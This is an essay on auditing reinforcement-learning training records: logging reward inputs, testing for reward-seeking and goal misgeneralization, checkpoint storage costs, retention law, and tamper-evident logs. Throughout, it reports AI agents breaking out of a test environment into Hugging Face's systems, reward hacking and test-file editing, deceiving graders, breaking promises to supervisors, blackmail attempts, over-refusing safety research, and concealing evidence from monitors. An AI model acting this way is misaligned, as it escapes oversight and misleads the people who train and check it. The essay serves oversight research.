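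A log of everything the reward code received would have shown the error in the first affected batch. Software could search each entry for passages from the model's chain of thought and alert an engineer to any it found. The log has to include the code's full input, because an environment might pass a whole transcript to a program that forwards only part of it to a judge.

Redwood proposes a simpler check: reading 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward function. If 8% of episodes are affected, the sample has a 99.98% chance of including at least one, but this only helps if the reader knows that the input shouldn't contain reasoning. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%, and reaching 95% would take roughly 30,000 examples. Searching every entry automatically would therefore be much better at finding the smaller of Anthropic's two errors.

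A judge may also see the reasoning without using it. To check, Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in a rollout and seeing whether the reward changes. If the judge's scores vary slightly each time, the software has to score both versions repeatedly. An auditor with stored rollouts and the original judge could run this test after training and recalculate the affected advantages without the reasoning. The results would show how strongly the error had rewarded or penalized particular kinds of reasoning, but not how much the final model had changed.

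### Looking back after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI used stored reasoning to investigate. In a technical report published that August, it describes searching millions of rollouts from past training and evaluation runs for related behavior.

The search found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment instead of doing the task as intended. In one run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, this behavior became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI believes this communication began as a generalization from training with an approved tool for cooperation, but it reports no experiment that tests this.

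This is good evidence that the conduct had precedents in training, and the individual examples show that some of those precedents earned positive reward. It is weaker evidence that the rewards caused the incident, because a model that is becoming more capable may find more ways around restrictions even if doing so earns no extra reward. OpenAI does not report a matched comparison of rewards like the one in the goblin investigation, or a retraining run without the rewarded episodes. It also attributes the incident partly to conditions in the test, including tasks that may have been impossible.

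The review relied on the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI found highly explicit about attempts to deceive automated graders. If the reward had penalized such admissions, the same search might have found far fewer cases. Errors like Anthropic's can therefore make reasoning records less useful to a later auditor, even when the software stores every word.

### What comparison can miss

OpenAI could find mentions of goblins with a text search. Most behaviors that would interest an auditor have no characteristic word, so someone has to train or prompt a model to label the rollouts. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, that part detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. One of the examples it missed was a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

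Cases the monitor misses weaken a matched comparison because they are counted as attempts without the behavior. Suppose four of eight attempts show a behavior and score 0.8, while the other four score 0.6, a true difference of 0.20. If the monitor finds only two of the four, the remaining six attempts average 0.67 and the difference appears to be 0.13. The problem is worse if the same tricks fool both the monitor and the grader, since the missed attempts may then be the most highly rewarded ones.

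The auditor also needs a suspected cause to test. OpenAI had a limited set of reward signals to compare, but some causes lie outside the rollouts. Anthropic, for example, believes its models' tendency to attempt blackmail in some tests came from pretraining. Comparing rewards from later training might show that none of them encouraged blackmail, but it would not reveal where the behavior came from.

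Other causes can be found only by examining a whole collection of training records. When a Claude model began refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, Anthropic traced the problem to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behavior. Anthropic showed that certain stylistic features of prompts caused refusals, then corrected the imbalance without training on safety research requests. Each example in such datasets can look harmless, so an auditor has to compare how often different kinds of prompt appear and what response the examples teach for each kind.

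A learned goal could be even harder to find if the model pursued it in every attempt. An auditor would have no attempts without the goal for comparison, and would have to search earlier checkpoints for the period when only some attempts showed it.

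## From a traced behavior to a claim about a goal

Several goals can earn the same reward in every recorded episode, so finding the episodes behind a behavior doesn't show which goal the model was pursuing. A solver that aims to write correct code, one that aims to pass the tests and one that aims to please the judge may all write the same program and score 1, in which case even a complete log would look the same for all three.

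### Goals that earn the same reward

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but was not pursuing the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. The agent earned it only by reaching the coin.

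A log of the whole run would not have revealed the problem, because "reach the coin", "go right" and "reach the wall" called for the same behavior in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this condition formally: training is ambiguous between two objectives if the same strategies are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. Bayes' rule shows why more data of this kind doesn't help an auditor choose between goals $g_1$ and $g_2$:

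$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid \text{log})}{P(g_2 \mid \text{log})} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{log} \mid g_1)}{P(\text{log} \mid g_2)}$$

If both goals predict the logged behavior equally well, the last fraction is 1. An auditor who thought $g_1$ three times as likely as $g_2$ before reading the log should think the same after reading a million episodes. A single well-chosen test can change the odds substantially. Suppose an agent would run past a relocated coin in 80% of levels if its goal were "go right" and in 5% if its goal were "reach the coin". Seeing the agent run past the coin once multiplies the odds in favor of "go right" by 16. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. It estimates a probability for each reward function that could explain a model's preferences, and the spread of those probabilities measures the remaining ambiguity.

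Training records can still be evidence against some goals. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer earns nothing for a puzzle that every attempt fails, so the rewards discouraged impossible puzzles. But no human attempted the puzzles, so the rewards can't distinguish a goal of writing puzzles that the solver usually fails from the goal in the "uh-oh" passage of outsmarting humans as well as machines.

In a loop that rewards majority answers, the log contains no independent answer key, so an auditor can't tell from it how often the majority was wrong. The auditor could find the episodes that rewarded a wrong answer by working out the correct answers afterwards.

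A few episodes that distinguish two goals may be enough to change which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the agent's tendency to ignore the coin by placing it at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. The original agent ignored coins partly because its training lacked such levels. Attribution methods would not have found that cause, because they score only logged episodes. In a self-training loop, the proposer generates the tasks, and if it keeps to familiar ones, it may never write the few that would distinguish two goals.

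### What the claim requires

To claim that certain episodes caused a goal to emerge, an auditor needs evidence that the behavior holds in new situations, that the proposed goal explains it better than rival goals do, that it appeared at a particular time, and that it would not have appeared without those episodes.

Testing an agent on new tasks of the usual kind is not enough to show which goal it learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where reaching a certain corner often worked just as well. Every training method, including those that taught the mouse to head for the corner, scored highly on levels where both goals called for the same behavior. The difference appeared only on levels where the cheese was away from the corner.

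An auditor may need a separate test for each rival goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguished "go right" from "reach the wall" by letting the CoinRun agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, which estimates the value of each situation, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. An auditor who inferred the agent's goal from logged value estimates would therefore have chosen the wrong one, even though the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned from the same episodes.

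The auditor also needs a baseline for what an agent would achieve by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding hazards, so its result doesn't establish that it was seeking coins.

The auditor can find out when the goal appeared by running the same test on successive checkpoints. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) did this for models fine-tuned on insecure code, saving a checkpoint every 5 steps of a 40-step run. On average, 93% of the learning on the coding task came before emergent misalignment appeared. The point at which a model learns a skill can therefore be a poor guide to when it starts misusing it. These models trained on a fixed dataset, but the procedure would work just as well on checkpoints from a self-training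 run.

The accuracy of a date from such tests depends on their sensitivity. If a checkpoint shows the behavior in 1% of test runs, 100 runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and about 300 are needed to reduce that chance to 5%. If the behavior stays once it has appeared, the auditor can save work by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half in which the change occurred, and so on. For the 131 updates before the "uh-oh" passage, this would mean testing about eight checkpoints. The auditor still can't rule out earlier episodes, because their effects may have built up before the test could detect them.

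The strongest evidence comes from counterfactual retraining, ideally with experience collected again from a checkpoint that predates the goal. Every retrained model then needs to be run on the tests that distinguished the rival goals. Measuring only the original behavior could be misleading, because removing the episodes from training might suppress the habit that revealed the goal but leave the goal in place.

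| Part of the claim | What the training record supplies | Fresh experiments on saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Holds in new situations | Situations the model has already met | Tests unlike anything in the log |
| Rival goals explain it less well | Episodes in which the rivals would have earned different rewards | Tests on which the rivals predict different behavior |
| Date of emergence | Checkpoints, and the first logged sign of the behavior | The same test on successive checkpoints |
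| Depends on these episodes | The suspected episodes and the state of training before them | Retraining with and without them, then all the tests again |

Even a successful counterfactual applies only to the starting model used. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test prompts before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards. Earlier training can also steer what a model learns from ambiguous data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) confirmed this by training models on documents about the desired behavior before fine-tuning them, although descriptions worked less well without direct examples. Training on the same logged episodes could therefore produce different goals in two models, so an auditor should claim only that the episodes caused the goal in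 the model being audited.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Reinforcement learning might plausibly teach a model the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues developed a test for this goal. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that tries to do what they want, so the test makes what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want.

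The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style, such as compact list comprehensions, and users who prefer explicit loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the gap in the grader's favor is

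$$R(\text{grader prefers them, users don't}) - R(\text{users prefer them, grader doesn't})$$

The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it. The team used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because capable models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The documents described the preferences of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, all six pairings of the four parties, and both ways of assigning the opposing preferences. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between the other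 parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to preferences in general.

Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Gap |
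|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second test, about falsifying reports. The individual percentages are harder to interpret than the gaps. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

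This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during the run. In their post on *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. The evidence doesn't identify the episodes responsible, and because all four checkpoints came from one run, it doesn't establish that other runs behave the same way.

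A comparison with reward-hacking models comes closer to a counterfactual. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the test files. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so their training had apparently taught them something broader than editing test files. But the comparison was with the original models, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the hacking and how much from reinforcement learning on code in general. Measuring that would require copies trained for just as long on tests they couldn't edit.

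The method also succeeded in most checks on models that the team had trained to please a known party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. A gap near zero is hard to interpret because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

Stored reasoning would not have adequately replaced these experiments. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness that the model never put into words.

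### The same rewards with a different prompt

Models can also learn different things from similar rewarded behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that rewarding a model for hacking its coding tasks could make it misbehave in unrelated situations. When they changed the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but misbehaved much less in other situations. One explanation is that hacking no longer goes against the developers' wishes when the prompt allows it, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model to act against those wishes.

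Other researchers have tested this technique, called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) changed training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted behavior. Models learned less of that behavior in four settings without losing much of the intended skill. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles that a model could cheat on by changing the code that checked its answer. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt included a line hinting at the loophole. The cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed that line after training.

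So two training runs could log the same hacks and the same rewards and still produce models with different goals. An auditor who searched only for rewarded hacks would find no difference between the logs. The full prompts, which belong in the minimum record, would reveal the extra line, but its meaning may not explain its effect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that the technique gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that part of its effect may come from training with any fixed prompt. A retraining experiment should therefore include a condition with an irrelevant fixed line.

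The cause of a goal need not resemble the goal. Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) report that rewards that look harmless can amplify misalignment. In the fine-tuning experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse a model's misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect came from the length of the responses. Someone reading those examples would probably have credited their content. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow training data has such broad effects. Auditors can therefore read the rewarded episodes to form hypotheses about a goal, but when they remove episodes and retrain to test those hypotheses, they should include some episodes that look innocent.

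### Whether "goal" is the right unit

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that an auditor should look for goals at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal can always be made more specific. A mouse that runs toward cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each of these can be specified further, for example by whether cheese tomorrow would do. In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model of the agent fits its behavior. An auditor who accepted this would explain dispositions, such as a tendency to edit test files when tests fail, and leave goals out of the report.

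Evidence from language models partly supports this objection. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found that most models they tested did not make full use of their abilities to pursue a given goal, although those models are now old. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) similarly reports that more recent models did not act to satisfy their measured preferences. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, but there is no comparable list of drives for language models, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out.

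A small experiment shows how easily an observer could infer a goal that a model doesn't have. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. It still reached the target 98.9% of the time. The model is better described as attracted to keys than as having the goal of collecting them.

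The main reply is that a list of observed behaviors doesn't predict what a model will do in a situation unlike those on the list. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an Alignment Forum post, compares several kinds of model that would hack their rewards during training. One seeks reward itself, another seeks reward to gain power later, and a third has only a collection of habits that happened to score well. The third is unlikely to invent a completely new strategy after deployment, but a capable model of either other kind might. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* makes a related case for using experiments and a model's internal activity to choose between such explanations.

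Højmark and colleagues' reward hackers support this reply. The hypothesis that the hackers seek reward predicts that they would change their coding style to suit the grader. A list of their hacks would include editing test files, but it would give no reason to expect this.

The two sides may be closer than they seem. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a philosophical view on which having a desire means having the right pattern of dispositions. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of task. An auditor can avoid much of the dispute by reporting a goal together with the rival explanations tested and the kinds of task covered. For example, "On short coding tasks, this checkpoint follows the grader's preferences over the users' by 30 points" is a claim about a disposition, but it also predicts behavior that is not in the training log.

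Such tests may still fail to distinguish some goals. Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. The two would behave differently once the grader lost its power over them, but an auditor would have to convince the model that this had happened, and the model may recognize the test.

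## What the records cost to store and how long they are kept

An auditor who wants to find out when a model acquired a goal, or to retrain it without certain episodes, needs checkpoints from the relevant part of the training run. But checkpoints take up far more space than all the text the model wrote, so a developer who wants to save money should delete checkpoints first and keep the text.

### The cost of one run

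Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps, with 128 tasks per step, 8 rollouts per task and 8,000 tokens per rollout. The run produces about 1.02 million rollouts and 8.2 billion tokens. At 4 bytes per token ID, storing all the IDs takes about 33 GB, which is less than the capacity of an ordinary phone.

A copy of the weights at 2 bytes each takes 16 GB, so saving one at every step takes 16 TB. To repeat an update, the auditor also needs the more precise 4-byte copy of each weight and AdamW's two running averages, at 4 bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per weight, or 112 TB for the run.

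The other sizes in this example assume that the model writes two proposals for every task it keeps, each with 4,000 tokens including the prompt. The judge reads the whole rollout, and its instructions and verdict add 500 tokens. Each task starts from 100 MB of files. The developer also saves a gradient sketch for each rollout, which compresses the rollout's gradient to 65,536 numbers for later attribution. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in one US region at $0.020 per GB per month. That is about $18.60 per TB per month, because Google Cloud's GB is 7% larger than a billion bytes.

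| Record | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts: token IDs | 33 GB | $0.61 |
| Rollouts: token probabilities | 33 GB | $0.61 |
| Rollouts: readable text | 33 GB | $0.61 |
| Proposals: token IDs, probabilities and text | 12 GB | $0.23 |
| Judge's input and verdicts, as text | 35 GB | $0.65 |
| Gradient sketches | 268 GB | $5 |
| Starting files for every task | 12.8 TB | $238 |
| Weights and optimizer state at every step | 112 TB | $2,086 |
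| Total | 125 TB | $2,332 |

The first five rows together cost less than $3 a month, and the last row accounts for almost 90% of the total. The figure for starting files is the least certain. An Absolute Zero-style puzzle needs none. Also saving 100 MB of files at the end of every rollout would add 102 TB and nearly double the bill.

The gap in storage cost widens with larger models, because more weights make each checkpoint larger without adding to the text if the number of tokens stays the same. For a model with a trillion weights, storing full checkpoints at every step would cost about $260,000 a month, compared with less than $3 for the text.

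Slower storage is much cheaper. At Google Cloud's archive rate, storing all 125 TB would cost about $140 a month, and Google charges for at least 365 days. Reading it all back would cost about $5,800, and sending it to an outside auditor over the internet would cost about $13,000 more. An auditor who needs the checkpoints would therefore do better to work in the developer's cloud account. The text is small enough to send anywhere.

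### Saving fewer checkpoints

A developer can save the full state only every $k$ steps and leave the auditor to recompute the steps between. If the run has $N$ steps, storing one full state for the whole retention period costs $s$, recomputing one update costs $u$, and auditors will eventually need $q$ states from random points in the run, then the expected cost is about

$$\text{cost}(k) = \frac{N s}{k} + q\,u\,\frac{k-1}{2}$$

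The storage cost falls as $k$ grows, but the auditor has to recompute more updates to reach each state. The cost is lowest at

$$k^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2 N s}{q\,u}}$$

Keeping one full state from the example for a year costs about $25. If recomputing an update costs $5 in computing time and auditors will need 20 states, the cheapest option is to keep a state about every 22 steps, which costs about $2,200 in total, compared with $25,000 for keeping every state. The formula overstates the cost of investigating one continuous stretch of training, because auditors recompute each update only once.

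The saving depends on repeating updates accurately, which requires the original software and usually the same type of GPU. These may be hard to find five years later. Without them, the auditor can recover the states between two checkpoints only approximately.

### Storing only the weights that changed

Hugging Face found that about 99% of 16-bit weights stay the same in a reinforcement learning update, so a developer can save a patch with just the new values. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found the same share in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, even though nearly all the weights had a nonzero gradient.

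Rounding the weights to 16 bits erases most single updates. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 that starts in the middle of its rounding range would need about 20 updates in the same direction before its 16-bit copy changed.

To make a patch, the software compares two consecutive 16-bit copies and lists the position and new value of every weight that differs. It stores the gaps between positions instead of the positions and compresses the result. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average patch was 108 MB, while a full copy was 14 GB. Applying a patch overwrites the old values without arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot build up over a long chain of patches. In every test, the rebuilt weights matched the originals exactly.

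Miahi and Belilovsky developed the patches to send new weights quickly to the machines that generate rollouts, but the same files could serve as an archive. With a full copy every $k$ steps and a patch at every step, $n$ steps take about

$$\lceil n/k \rceil \times 14\text{ GB} + n \times 108\text{ MB}$$

Storing 1,000 steps this way, with a full copy every 50, takes 388 GB instead of 14 TB and costs about $7 a month. Based on the reported timings, an auditor could rebuild any step from the nearest earlier full copy with less than two minutes of processing, not counting the download. That is far quicker than recomputing up to 49 updates.

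*SparseRL-Sync* (2026), from a second group, found much the same on a 30-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights changed between synchronizations, but the effect was weak at 32 bits. Storing patches therefore saves little space on the 32-bit weights and the optimizer's state, which make up 96 of the 112 GB in the example. An auditor with only the 16-bit patches could test the model at every step and rescore its rollouts, but could not repeat its updates exactly.

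In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and preference training, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. They counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so these percentages would overstate the space saved by an exact archive that stored only the changed weights. In one run, about 8% of the weights received updates that later canceled out. An auditor who compared only the first and last checkpoints would miss those changes, even though they may have affected which tasks the model wrote in the meantime.

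Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to training on text close to what the model would write anyway, while Miahi and Belilovsky attribute it to small learning rates and coarse rounding. The rounding explanation fits the 32-bit measurements better. It also implies that patches would grow if a developer raised the learning rate, although in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

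Patches would save much less in pretraining, where the weights move further. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) compressed the differences between pretraining checkpoints without losing any information. For 16-bit weights saved 1,000 steps apart late in the training of the language model BLOOM, the differences took 33% of the original space. For a model with 32-bit weights, they took 79%, because the last digits of each number were close to random.

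Srinivasan Ashok did not test optimizer states or reinforcement learning. If the 32-bit parts of the example also shrank to 79% of their size, full states with 16-bit patches would still take about 76 TB. Halving the gap between checkpoints from 10,000 to 5,000 steps reduced the average size of each difference by 8% but would require twice as many files, so total storage would increase.

Some methods save more space by giving up exact recovery. *D-QRELO* (2026) stores one pretrained model and, for each model fine-tuned from it, a compressed approximation of the difference. If each compressed difference is a fraction $\rho$ of the size of a full model, $K$ fine-tuned models take as much space as $1 + \rho K$ full ones. An auditor could probably still use the approximate models to look for a strong behavior, but not to check whether a recorded update produced the next checkpoint. There is little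 reason to give up exact recovery for reinforcement learning, since exact patches already shrink 16-bit checkpoints about a hundredfold.

### Training methods that need less storage

The developer can save more by deciding before the run to train low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model while its original weights stay frozen. If the adapters contain 1% as many weights as the model, saving their full state at every step of the example takes about 1.1 TB and costs $21 a month. The auditor can then repeat any update without recomputing earlier ones.

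However, an ordinary training run can't be compressed into adapters afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues found that although reinforcement learning changed few weights, the changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so no small pair of matrices could reproduce them exactly. Training with adapters to save space may also produce a model that behaves differently, and a developer couldn't tell from the records what unrestricted training on the same tasks would have produced.

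Evolution strategies allow even smaller records. These methods train a model without calculating gradients. In the basic version that *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies to language models, the software makes $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise to each one's weights and scores each copy on the tasks. It then moves the original weights toward the noise that earned higher rewards:

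$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\varepsilon(s_n)$$

Here $w_n$ is a number computed from the rewards, and $\varepsilon(s_n)$ is the noise that a random number generator produces from the seed $s_n$. The same seed always produces the same noise, so the software can discard the noise and recreate it later. *ESSAM* (2026) uses this to save memory during training. MeZO, an earlier method, also recreates its random changes from seeds.

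The same property keeps the training history small. With 30 copies per step and 12 bytes for each seed and its number, 1,000 steps take 360 KB. An auditor with this history and the starting weights could rebuild the model at any step without generating any tokens.

An exact rebuild has to repeat all the original arithmetic, even steps meant to cancel out. ESSAM's software adds noise to the weights to test a copy, then subtracts it, but because of rounding this may not restore exactly the same weights. A single missing seed would also make all later weights unrecoverable, so it is still worth saving a full checkpoint occasionally.

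Seeds and rewards record only how the weights changed. The developer still has to store the tasks, rollouts and judgments to explain why one copy scored better than another. An episode affects an update only through its copy's reward, so an auditor can find its immediate effect by recalculating the $w_n$ without it. Gradient scores such as TracIn would not fit this kind of training, because they assume that each example changes the weights through its own gradient.

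| Method | Storage for weights in the example | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full state every 50 steps | 2.2 TB | Exact states in between, if the original software or hardware is gone |
| 16-bit copy every 50 steps, with patches | 0.44 TB | The ability to repeat updates |
| Approximate differences | Depends on the compression | Exact weights at every step |
| Adapters, full state at every step | 1.1 TB | Evidence of what unrestricted training would have done |
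| Seeds and rewards | Under 1 MB, plus 16 GB of starting weights | Gradients that explain the updates, and all later weights if an entry is missing |

For an ordinary run, the first two methods work well together. They take about 2.7 TB and cost $50 a month, compared with $2,086 a month for storing the full state at every step. The auditor can load the 16-bit model from any step immediately and only needs to recompute to repeat an update.

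After that saving, the starting files would take up the most space. Many tasks in a software environment begin from the same state, so the developer can store each distinct state once and refer to it by an identifier. If the 128,000 tasks in the example used only 1,000 different starting states, the files would take 100 GB instead of 12.8 TB. In a repeatable environment, the logged actions are enough to recreate later states, so the developer doesn't need to save those.

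Gradient sketches are the easiest item to drop, because an auditor with the tokens and weights can calculate them later. Keeping only the sketches would be a poor choice, because a sketch of a whole rollout can't be divided into scores for individual tokens or passages. Those scores gave the most consistent result in Nautiyal's tests.

### Reasons to delete records

Text is cheap to store, so developers are more likely to delete it for privacy, secrecy or security than to save money. A model that only writes and solves number puzzles produces almost no personal information. But if a model's tasks draw on customer conversations, or its tools read web pages and emails, its rollouts may contain names, addresses or medical details. European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so the developer would need to justify keeping those rollouts for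 a future audit.

Prompts and reward code can also be trade secrets, and rollouts from a strong model could help a competitor train its own. The security risk is greater, because every saved checkpoint is another copy of the model that someone could steal, and rollouts from cybersecurity tasks may contain working attacks. These risks are stronger reasons to restrict access and remove particular passages than to delete everything, because an auditor can often work inside the developer's systems without taking a copy.

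Developers may need records long after a training run ends, as the OpenAI investigations show. OpenAI traced the goblins months after it first noticed them, and its review of the Hugging Face break-in drew on past training runs. Deleting rollouts 30 days after training would have prevented much of this work. A reasonable minimum is to keep the text for as long as anyone uses the model or another model trained on its outputs. The developer could delete most of the full checkpoints sooner if it keeps enough to recompute the rest.

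### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has published some of its plans for keeping data, but they mostly concern how customers use its models. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company set out in February 2026 to study its retention policies. Many customers have an agreement that Anthropic will not keep their data, and the company wanted to know how to offer this without missing serious misuse. It finished an internal report on March 29.

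On May 5, Anthropic decided not to set a new public goal with a deadline. Instead, it was starting a "major project" to improve data retention for certain future models for safety reasons, and it promised to explain its thinking publicly. The notes do not mention training rollouts.

A separate goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), to have centralized records of all critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, comes closer to what an auditor would need. Anthropic plans to use AI to search these records for signs of theft, sabotage or manipulated training, including by AI models. Training runs presumably count as critical activities, but the public version does not specify whether the records will include every rollout or how long Anthropic will keep them.

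Anthropic also tried checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against the principles it wants Claude to follow. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Stopping may be a sensible use of staff time, but it doesn't justify discarding the data, because a reviewer looking for clear violations in a sample would probably have ignored a few playful mentions of goblins.

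### What the law requires

None of the main laws on advanced AI clearly requires developers to keep individual training rollouts. The EU AI Act's logging rule covers events that high-risk systems record while in operation. For example, a hiring system's logs might show which applicants it rejected, but not which training episodes led it to reject them. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months.

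The Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant. Developers must document the training process, including what they designed the model to optimize for, and describe the type, origin and amount of training data. A developer could probably meet this duty for a self-training loop by describing the proposer, judge and reward formula and giving the number of episodes. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice provides a form for this information, which signatories agree to keep for ten years after releasing the model. The form covers categories of data, such as synthetic data, not single examples.

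US state laws also focus on summaries and safety procedures. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data. Its frontier model law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. If they remove sensitive passages from the published documents, they must keep the full versions for five years. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Lawmakers have since amended it, and even the earlier version covered only safety tests, not training episodes.

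Regulators can sometimes demand more than these documents. The European Commission, for instance, can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for further information to check compliance with the Act. But that information won't help much in reconstructing a self-training run if the developer has already deleted the rollouts.

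## Making changes and gaps in the records visible

A developer that keeps every rollout may still be unable to convince an outsider that the records are genuine, because the developer runs the training, writes the log and usually stores it. An auditor who receives the files years later needs a way to tell whether anyone has edited them or left some out.

### Who could alter a record

Staff have the easiest access to the records. An engineer might delete the traces of an embarrassing mistake, such as giving the reward function access to the model's reasoning. Accidents are probably more common. A cleanup script can remove the wrong folder, and a restarted run can overwrite the files of the earlier attempt. An intruder who has tampered with the training data also has a reason to remove the evidence.

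The model in training might also tamper with the log, which is a newer concern. It normally can't reach the log, but a model that learns by running code may find a way, just as OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment in July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts AI systems as well as employees as insiders. It covers the risk that models working inside an AI company could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

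In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. It urged developers to treat the tools that record what these systems do as security-critical. Later that month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

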